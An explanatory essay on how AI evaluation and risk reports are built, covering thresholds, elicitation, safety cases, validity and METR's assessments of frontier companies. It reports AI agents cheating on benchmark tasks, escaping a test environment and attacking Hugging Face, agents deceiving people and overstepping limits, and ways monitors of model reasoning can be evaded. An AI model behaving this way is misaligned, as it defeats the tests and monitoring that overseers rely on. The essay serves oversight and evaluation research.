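# The structure and scope of AI capability and safety evaluation reports

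## What is an AI evaluation report, and who relies on it?

An AI evaluation report describes what its authors tested or examined in an artificial intelligence system, what they found, and what they conclude. It may cover what the system can do, such as write software or break into a computer network, or how much harm its use could cause. AI developers write these reports about their own models, often to accompany a release. A few outside organisations also write them, sometimes with a developer's help.

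Most readers cannot repeat the tests because they have no access to unreleased models, private test questions or a company's internal records. They therefore have to decide how far to rely on the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves on safety.

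### From a test to a decision

In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a long account of its testing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the part on biological threats, which describes a task for teams of people working with the model. Each team worked on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths and wrote a report, which graders scored.

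No report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, and 13 of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Anthropic interpreted these mixed results to mean that the model is a strong assistant for literature review and computational analysis but a poor judge of which ideas are new and which technical details matter.

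Anthropic then compared that assessment with a threshold it had set in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly earlier model, defines CB-1 as capabilities relating to the synthesis of known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 as those relating to novel ones. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. It released the model as Fable 5.2, with tighter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.2, with more permissive ones.

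The five steps are a task, a score, an interpretation, a comparison with a threshold, and a decision. A reader can accept one step but question another. For example, Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but wants to know what higher number would have changed it.

Sometimes the score itself is unreliable. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on many of the tasks. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR got about 11.3 hours if it counted the cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted it as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it excluded those attempts. METR called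 none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's top threshold for AI self-improvement, a judgement it could not have based on the time horizon alone.

### Threshold, threat model, elicitation and harness

A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, that triggers a stated response. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and a model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development.

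A company therefore does not always withhold a model that crosses a threshold. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on software, and found two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine. OpenAI declared the model Critical in cybersecurity, released it, and restricted its most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, Mowshowitz records in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and OpenAI released it with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet. Between the two releases, OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've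 entered the AGI era*.

A threat model describes a path by which a system could lead to a given harm. For example, a few people with some laboratory training want to grow a dangerous virus, their procedure keeps failing, and they learn from a chatbot which step to fix. Testers use the threat model to decide what to measure. Here they would measure the chatbot's skill at troubleshooting laboratory work. A high score on textbook biology would be weak evidence of whether it could help these people.

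Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability, using prompts, tools, extra training and computing power. Without it, a low score on a dangerous task is ambiguous, since the model may have been unable to do the task or may have refused. When Anthropic tested how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, it used a variant with reduced safety training, which answers requests that the public version might refuse. Refusals are therefore less likely to lower the score, which makes it a better measure of ability.

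The harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions. It can change a score substantially, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This benchmark (a standard set of test problems) puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that let it keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. That harness clears the reasoning after every move. Business Standard notes that the model was the same in both runs. The lower score is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, while the higher one is closer to what Astra can do when it keeps its memory. A report that gives either score without naming the harness leaves out the reason for the gap of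 about 37 percentage points.

### The kinds of document

The oldest of these formats is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. They were concerned about software that worked for some people and failed for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and such faults were discovered only after the products were in use. The card therefore lists the model's developer and version, its intended and unsuitable uses, how its developers measured it and on what data, and how its results differ between groups of people. The paper's two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic comment detector.

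Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 of them and found that having one had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. The format also came to cover more kinds of testing. Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, intended for anyone interested in the model's safety testing, includes chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) treats "model card" and "system card" as names for the same kind of document, as current usage often does.

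Model cards and system cards do different jobs. A model card helps someone decide whether a model suits a purpose. A developer publishes a system card with a model's release to describe the model's tests, safeguards and known limits, and usually has to use it to defend the release as well. Anthropic wrote its system card for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, for the general public, and the summary covers both weapons thresholds and election integrity within two pages.

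In a risk report, a developer argues how much risk its models and its own use of them pose. Developers publish these reports at regular intervals rather than with each model release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, calls for one every three to six months. Mowshowitz lists the required contents in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: facts, threat models, evidence, mitigations, analyses of risk and reviews of past decisions. The August 2026 edition has 186 pages and covers four threat models, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026). Anthropic publishes the reports for outsiders, but they are also read by people with some power over the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, may ask for an external review of the report, though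 Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for this edition.

In an independent evaluation, people outside the AI company gather evidence and reach their own conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's researchers interviewed staff and worked with internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The assessment is intended for the public and policymakers, who cannot see inside the company. Outside evaluators do not always need a company's permission. METR labels most of its model evaluations "Partnership", but it tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in June 2025 with "No company involvement".

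An external reviewer reads a developer's report and judges in writing whether its argument supports its conclusions, for readers who have seen only the public version. METR (2025) did this for a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR has since reviewed the parts of Anthropic's later risk reports that deal with automated research, most recently in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion and still find the reasoning inadequate, so saying only that METR agreed does not fully describe a review.

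Incident investigations examine what AI models have already done, rather than testing what they are able to do, as a benchmark does. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped the isolated environment of a test, found an unauthorised way to communicate, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR investigated alongside Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Their report, which METR lists on its *Featured Research* page under 26 August, covers what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. It gives the public an outside account of events that only OpenAI would otherwise have described.

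### What different readers need

To decide whether and when to release a model, a developer's leaders need to know which thresholds it has met, how close it came to the others, and whether the safeguards hold. A higher benchmark score is mostly irrelevant to that decision unless it bears on a threshold.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would help policymakers understand how a system may fail or succeed in ways that affect people, and know what to ask about it. A regulator responsible for several companies also needs answers it can compare across them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to providing these than any system card can, because it examines Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks.

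Other researchers need a detailed account of the method. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, with a single correct answer to pick. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on the version that requires every correct answer, and Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. A researcher who knew only the scores in OpenAI's report would have missed the improvement.

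Journalists have room for one or two numbers, and they need to know how uncertain those numbers are. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, found that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Infobae reported in a headline that Anthropic's models now advance twice as fast as before, but gave the range of 1.3 to 3 times further down in the article.

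Customers want to know whether a product will do the job, what it costs and where it fails. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is written for them, with sections on professional work, coding and cost. The launch page also covers safety, but a hospital would need a system card for detailed results on medical questions. People affected by a product they didn't choose are even easier to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues wanted them to be able to use model cards to seek a remedy, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays the concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than those affected by a model's outputs.

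Developers often try to write one report for all readers. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the health results begin on page 17, those on hallucinations (confident false statements) on page 19, and the assessment against the company's danger thresholds on page 71. Such reports can be hard to use because they are long and because readers can interpret the same result differently. Among the models that Anthropic compared in its agent tests, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security work and refused malicious requests least often. A security firm may welcome this result, while a regulator may be concerned by it. Both should know that Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in the commercial product, so the results describe the model's own tendencies and not how the product would respond to a customer or an attacker. If a report doesn't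 say which of these a test measures, readers may make different assumptions.

### Where readers run into trouble

"The risk is low" may mean that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, or that it adds little to the danger other companies' models have already created. The second could be true of a very dangerous model if the others are dangerous too. As Mowshowitz explains, Anthropic's policy calls for its risk reports to be candid about the chance of catastrophe even when the added danger is small, but a reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell which is meant.

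Sound figures can look contradictory when reports don't state their scope. Anthropic's card for a model called Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration of its progress at 1.7 times, and METR soon afterwards put it at nearly 2. According to Infobae, METR explained that it had included data from models Anthropic had not yet released.

Outsiders cannot check some claims in these reports. METR states at the top of its assessment that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He defended the decision by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but the public still has to trust METR on much of what it found.

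## How can a report be organised so that its main questions stand apart?

If a report answers each question separately, readers can check the reasoning even when they have to take some of the evidence on trust. Two questions about the same models can have different answers. For example, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on automated research and agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These answers are compatible because models should cross an early warning threshold before they become dangerous.

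Authors can keep a report's main questions apart by writing a separate argument for each. They start with a question that evidence could answer either way and state their answer as a claim. They then list the premises that lead from the test results to the claim, attach evidence to each premise, and say what would show the premise to be wrong.

### Asking a question that evidence can answer

"Is this model safe?" is a poor question for a report because the authors can make almost any result fit by changing what they mean by "safe". A better question is "Can this model, with the best tools its developer can give it, complete at least half of the software tasks that take an engineer a week?" A high enough score would mean yes, but a low score would mean no only if the testers had tried hard enough to get a high one.

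Authors can check a question before running tests by writing down, for each possible answer, a result that would lead them to it. If they can't think of a result that would make them answer yes, they have already made up their minds and the tests will add nothing.

A claim in the report has to answer the question that was asked. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes claims about outcomes (for example, that a system is safe enough) from claims about process (for example, that its developer tested it with state-of-the-art techniques). The process claim could be true even if the system failed every test, so it doesn't answer whether the system is safe enough.

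*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) examines what AI companies say about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, finds the companies' claims too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She adds that no company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions.

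### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries have organised documents around claims for decades. One such document is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a given setting. The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). People who work on healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning have since adopted them.

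Many safety cases have a claims-arguments-evidence structure. The main claim is at the top, and beneath it are narrower claims that would together make it true. An argument explains why they are enough. Writers keep dividing the claims until a test result, an inspection or a record can directly support each of the narrowest ones.

Suppose a developer claims that outsiders cannot steal its model. It might divide this into claims about its network, staff and buildings, and attach the results of a simulated break-in to each. A reader could accept all three sets of results and still reject the argument because the developer overlooked a supplier with access to its computers. This omission would have been harder to notice if the developer had only listed its security tests.

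Safety case writers often draw these arguments as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation, one common system, uses boxes for claims and evidence and lines to show which of them support which. The diagram is optional, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* names four things a safety case needs: an argument, evidence, an objective and a scope. The writers must explain separately why the evidence is relevant and why it is sufficient. For instance, a test of textbook biology is relevant to whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but it isn't sufficient to settle that question.

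One drawback of this method is that safety cases can become very long, because they include analyses of both the whole system and its components. Engineers also keep a safety case up to date for as long as the system is in use, which is more work for an AI developer that changes its models every few months than for the operator of a power station.

A safety case is meant to show that a system is safe enough, whereas an evaluation report may conclude that it isn't. Evaluators can borrow the structure of a safety case, but they shouldn't fix the main claim until they have seen the evidence.

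Cotra has a deeper doubt about using safety cases for loss of control. She notes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those benchmarks. She would prefer that outside investigators work as scientists do, forming hypotheses about risk and testing them in many different ways, rather than trying to prove or disprove the claims in a safety case.

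This is a good reason not to treat a safety case for an AI model as a finished proof, but a weaker reason to give up the structure, since an investigator with a hypothesis also has to explain why a piece of evidence bears on it. When there is no good method for testing a premise, authors can still list it and leave the space beside it nearly empty so that readers see the gap. Some readers may still mistake a complete diagram for complete evidence.

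### From a score to a claim

The premise authors most often leave unstated is that the test measures what the claim is about. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) offers a method from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, for examining this premise.

A report can separate measurements, evaluations and claims, which reports tend to mix. Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The score of 75 per cent is a measurement. Interpreting it as proficiency in competition algebra is an evaluation. Saying that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human is a claim, and the score supports it much less than it supports the evaluation.

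How much support a claim needs depends partly on what it is about. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish criteria, which testers can measure directly, from constructs, which are abstract and which testers can only measure indirectly. Accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. Good results on Olympiad problems are reasonable evidence that a model can answer the textbook questions, because the two often involve similar techniques. The same results are poor evidence of expert-level human reasoning, which also involves common sense and the ability to adapt.

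A test that is too narrow to support one claim may therefore be good enough for a more limited one. Authors whose evidence is too weak for a claim can often keep the test and narrow the claim.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test score, so it depends on the claim as well as the test. Salaudeen and colleagues describe five kinds. To illustrate them, suppose a chatbot scores well on a medical examination, and its developer claims that hospitals can rely on its advice.

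- Content validity concerns coverage. The examination might leave out conditions that patients often have.
- Criterion validity concerns agreement with a standard that people already trust. Here this could be senior doctors' ratings of the advice the chatbot gives to real patients.
- Construct validity concerns whether the test measures the right ability. A model might pass by remembering textbooks and still have poor clinical judgement.
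- External validity concerns whether the result holds elsewhere, for instance when patients describe their symptoms in their own words.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the score. If hospitals buy chatbots on the strength of examination results, developers will train chatbots to pass examinations.

Scores can have legal consequences too. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act mentions benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have considerably more obligations. If the benchmarks don't measure the risk, the extra obligations may fall on the wrong developers.

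Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) shortens the framework for policymakers to what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of difficult science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. GPQA is rigorous, so a better benchmark wouldn't solve the problem, and the people citing it would have to claim less or find other evidence.

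For some risks, authors can't yet establish every kind of validity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the framework to tests that bear on loss of control, but leaves out criterion validity because there are no established gold-standard measures to compare the tests with. Anyone who builds a test of whether a model would resist human control should list this gap among the weak points of their argument.

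Readers also need to know how the testers produced each score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides a test into parts that testers can describe separately, including the ability under test, the task, the exact system, the inputs, the person or model that judges the outputs, the metric and the analysis. The description of the system should cover its version, settings and tools, and any limit on how much computing it could use.

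Carro and colleagues also warn against confusing the quality that testers care about with the metric they use for it. A tester who cares whether code is correct might count how many automatic checks it passes. Code can pass every check and still fail in a situation that no check covers. If a report says only that the code was "92 per cent correct", readers have no way of knowing that the checks may have missed such failures.

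### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer must tighten its security if its software-writing model can complete 50 per cent of the tasks that take a skilled engineer a week. The developer set this threshold in advance. Testers give the model 100 of these tasks, and it completes 12. The developer wants to publish a rule-out claim, in this case that the model is below the threshold.

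Some of the result is luck. With a different 100 tasks of the same kind, the model might have completed 9 or 16. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how much difference this could make, and a standard formula for it, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p* is the observed success rate (0.12), *n* is the number of tasks (100) and *z* is 1.96 for an interval of 95 per cent. The result runs from 7.0 to 19.8 per cent, or about 7 to 20. Even the upper end is far below 50, so luck in the choice of tasks is very unlikely to explain why the model fell short.

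But the interval covers only that kind of luck. It describes how the model performs with the prompts, tools and computing budget the testers gave it, while the threshold concerns what the model can do. The upper bound is 19.8 per cent and the threshold is 50 per cent, so the claim would fail if better elicitation could multiply the success rate by more than about 2.5.

So the argument assumes that better elicitation would improve the result by less than 2.5 times, and the 100 tasks don't test that assumption. Running more tasks would help a little. If the model completed 120 tasks out of 1,000, the interval would narrow to between 10.1 and 14.2 per cent, and the claim would hold even if better elicitation improved the result by about 3.5 times. But no number of tasks would raise that figure above 4.2, which is 50 divided by 12, so the developer could spend heavily on more tasks and still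 not know whether its claim was true.

The elicitation premise therefore needs its own section and evidence. The developer could have a second team spend a month improving the model's tools and instructions, and report how much the score rose. It could also report how much similar work raised the scores of its earlier models. A limit of 2.5 times looks comfortable if past efforts typically raised scores by half, but not if one of them tripled a score.

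The whole argument fits in a small table.

| Premise | Evidence the developer could attach | What would overturn the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The testers scored the 100 attempts correctly. | Engineers read a sample of the successes and failures. | The scoring program rejected many correct solutions, or the model cheated. |
| The tasks resemble the work that the threshold concerns. | The developer compares them with its own recent projects. | The model does far better on real projects than on the test. |
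| Better elicitation would raise the success rate by less than 2.5 times. | A second team tries to improve the score, and reports the gain. | A new harness lets the model complete 31 or more of the same tasks. |

Authors are most likely to leave out the last column, because critics can use it to see where to look. But it also helps the authors when a new harness comes out six months later, because they know which premise to check and don't have to start again.

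A claim can still hold when one of its premises turns out to be false. If a new harness let the model complete 31 tasks, the new interval would run from about 23 to 41 per cent. The model would still be below the threshold, but a further improvement of only 1.2 times could take the upper bound past it. An honest developer would probably withdraw the rule-out claim at that point, or tighten its security as if the model had crossed the threshold.

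The validity questions also limit the claim. At best, the developer has shown that its model can't complete half of the software tasks of a certain kind. AI research also involves choosing what to study and interpreting the results, so if the threshold is about research, the developer needs another premise to conclude that the model can't speed it up.

### One question about four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, applies this kind of structure to a much harder question. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also wanted to know how well such a deployment would withstand the companies' security and monitoring.

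METR planned from the start to assess the near-term risk of loss of control across frontier AI companies, as its *Progress Report* (2025) announced. Each of the four companies then let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model works through a problem. The companies also shared non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company and then the public one, under terms that let the companies withhold some information.

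METR presented six key facts under the headings of means, motive and opportunity. Agents need all three to deliberately start a rogue deployment and keep it going, and assessing each one requires a different kind of evidence.

The means are the harmful actions that agents are able to take. The evidence in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) included six benchmarks (four of them METR's own), information from the companies, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Where progress is easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. One example is MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Agents were significantly weaker when a task called for strategic judgement, stealth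 or anticipating an adversary.

Motive concerns whether agents would attempt harmful actions. To assess it, METR relied heavily on real incidents, of which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44. METR graded each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded the user's intent and how much it did to avoid detection. It found that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

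The 44 incidents came from public documents, private reports by the companies and cheating in METR's own tests. They show that this behaviour occurs but not how often, because a company that looks harder will find more. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour and to benchmarks of how inclined a model is to misbehave. Someone who trusts those methods more might reach a different view of motive.

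Opportunity concerns whether harmful actions would succeed despite the companies' safeguards. METR found that the most advanced models needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so people monitoring that reasoning would probably notice a plan to cause harm. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality and were not foolproof.

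One piece of this evidence shows why the premises between a result and a claim matter. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and got past existing monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would find this very hard, because they have to do in writing the kind of thinking the researcher did in notes and brainstorming. Monitors that also covered those notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR's conclusion depends on the premise that models can't plan without writing the plan down, so it would not hold for a model that could reason at length without doing so.

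METR combined its findings from the three headings and concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

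The structure lets readers see that the reassuring half of this conclusion depends mainly on means. METR judged that agents were not yet capable enough, but did not conclude that they lacked the motive or that safeguards would stop every attempt. Because METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, a reader in late 2026 should be much less reassured than one in May. A weakness of the conclusion is the word "plausibly", which gives no probability. One reader may take it to mean one chance in ten and another an even chance.

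METR's Frontier Risk Report has a narrower subject than its title suggests. In a thread reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR said that it focused on agents intentionally causing harm within an AI company, so the report is not a guide to how much a chatbot would help a stranger build a weapon. The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies, so a customer can't use the report to find out which is safest.

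### Three questions about loss of control

METR later proposed a different division in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which lists three subjects on which the public needs more evidence: alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research.

The alignment question concerns how a developer's models behave when its own staff use them. Investigators would analyse the developer's internal incidents and ask whether its training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. They would need to ask about training because a low number of incidents could mean either that the models are well behaved or that training has removed the visible signs of a problem without fixing it.

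The control question is whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them. Investigators can study this without deciding whether the agents would try to. If the safeguards would stop an agent that did try, the developer can tolerate more doubt about alignment.

The acceleration question is how much AI is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities inside a company. The answer affects how long any other finding stays current. If progress becomes twice as fast, a judgement that would have been valid for a year may be valid for only six months.

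Alignment, control and acceleration can be separate questions because an answer to any one of them can be useful by itself. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic dealt only with acceleration, and its estimate that AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress matters to a policymaker whatever the state of Anthropic's monitoring. Separating the questions also lets different specialists work on them, and lets investigators update one answer without repeating the whole assessment. Means, motive and opportunity, however, are parts of one answer, because readers can't judge from a finding on motive alone whether a rogue deployment could happen.

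Authors should choose between the two structures based on what they want to find out. If they want to know whether one particular harm could happen, they need to know whether all its conditions hold, so the conditions make good headings. If they want to keep the public informed about a company over several years, a few lasting questions that they can answer repeatedly make more sense.

### Findings, judgements and process notes

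Authors should also separate what they found from what they think it means. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* describes its process in one part, presents the six facts in another and gives its overall assessment in a third. A reader who thinks the assessment is too mild can accept the facts and draw a harsher conclusion. If METR had mixed its opinions into the account of each test, that reader would first have to work out which sentences were observations.

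Cotra wants outside investigators to let readers see the evidence and form their own views. She argues that readers will usually have to trust that the investigators aren't lying, but as far as possible shouldn't have to trust the investigators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Access to the evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, because they can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence or whether the evaluator was being kind to a company.

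Findings and judgements can't be fully separated. METR made a judgement when it called something an "incident", and another when it chose to grade incidents by deceptiveness. But some statements are much easier to check than others. A second investigator could confirm from the records that an agent broke out of its test environment, but it is much harder to establish that the agent did so because of how its developer trained it.

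The Decoder describes a proposal from METR to separate what happened from why it happened when investigating serious incidents. Investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions, with what safeguards, and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the root cause in training and deployment. The account of events remains useful even if the explanation turns out to be wrong.

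Process notes record how the authors worked, such as what access they had, which draft they read and who could remove material. Most readers don't need all of this. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version it received on 3 March. It wrote a separate review of each version and described its process and the differences between the two reviews in an appendix. Readers who want to know whether Anthropic's argument is sound can skip the appendix, while those who notice that the reviews differ can use it to find out why.

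Some process notes belong at the front of a report because they affect how far a reader should rely on the rest. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR put a redaction summary above the executive summary, explaining that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and that the review described every removal important to METR's conclusions. The *Frontier Risk Report* also opens with a redaction summary, next to the dates of the assessment. Busy readers often stop after the first page, so it should include anything that would change their minds about the conclusion.

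### When risks combine

Separating a report's main questions can hide how risks combine. A company might receive three moderately reassuring answers about its models and still be in serious danger because the same weakness underlies all three.

Suppose, for illustration, that a report puts the chance that a company's agents have the means to cause some harm at 50 per cent, the chance that they have the motive at 20 per cent, and the chance that they have the opportunity at 20 per cent. A reader who multiplies these gets 2 per cent, but multiplying them assumes that they are independent. Training that gives agents a motive might also teach them to conceal it, and so give them the opportunity as well. If agents with the motive always had the means and the opportunity too, the same three figures would give a 20 per cent chance of all three together, ten times as high.

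METR's three questions are connected in a similar way. If training suppresses the signs of misalignment, investigators will find few incidents and may judge alignment too favourably. The monitors may miss the same signs, which would make the assessment of control too favourable as well. Faster research would bring more capable agents sooner and give the company less time to discover either mistake.

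The objection is right about reports that give only the separate answers, but it doesn't justify going back to a single overall verdict. Separate answers at least let a reader ask what they have in common, whereas someone who reads only that the risk is 2 per cent can't tell that the authors assumed independence, let alone correct for it.

The better remedy is to answer the questions separately and then combine the answers in an additional part, as METR did with means, motive and opportunity in its final assessment. In that part, the authors should say which answers depend on the same evidence or assumption, and how the overall conclusion would change if that evidence or assumption turned out to be wrong. In the invented case, they would have to say whether training could produce both the motive and the ability to hide it. If they don't know, they should give the whole range from 2 to 20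 per cent rather than a single figure.

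## Should a report settle one disputed question or assess the whole system?

A narrow report addresses one disputed question, such as how much AI is speeding up AI research. A broad report tries to cover all the most serious risks from a model or a company, which takes a lot of work because evaluators have to answer several questions and then combine the answers. With a few months and a small team, they can investigate one question thoroughly or many questions less thoroughly.

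Most reports are narrow in one respect and broad in another. A system card covers many risks but usually only one model. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic addressed one question but drew on a series of models, including some Anthropic had not released. Authors can therefore decide separately how many risks and how many models to cover.

### Why answer only one question?

Some questions need more work than a chapter of a long report allows. Kwa (2026) used public figures to estimate how much coding agents were helping Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with him. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they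 can't inspect the code.

Public benchmark scores have a similar limitation. Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had sped up compared with a single straight trend from 2023 onward. In the best fit, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other curves fitted each measure well, so Epoch could not give a precise rate. A much better estimate required access to a company's internal records and weeks to study them.

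A report on a single question is also easier to staff. Someone who can tell whether a rise in code output means a rise in research output probably can't tell whether a laboratory protocol would produce a dangerous virus. A broad report needs both kinds of expert, and an editor who understands both fields well enough to notice when one of them has made a mistake.

A report that settles one question is also easier to check, because readers have only one chain of reasoning to follow. A direct answer can show readers that their earlier opinion was wrong. A general verdict that risk is "low" rarely does this, because people with very different expectations can all agree with it.

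### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026, after about 11 weeks of work.

According to the extracts that Mowshowitz reproduces, METR received benchmark scores for internal models, records of the computing power used in training, headcounts, figures for code output and spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of topics but excluded particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions.

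The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built to combine many benchmark scores into one. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}}$$

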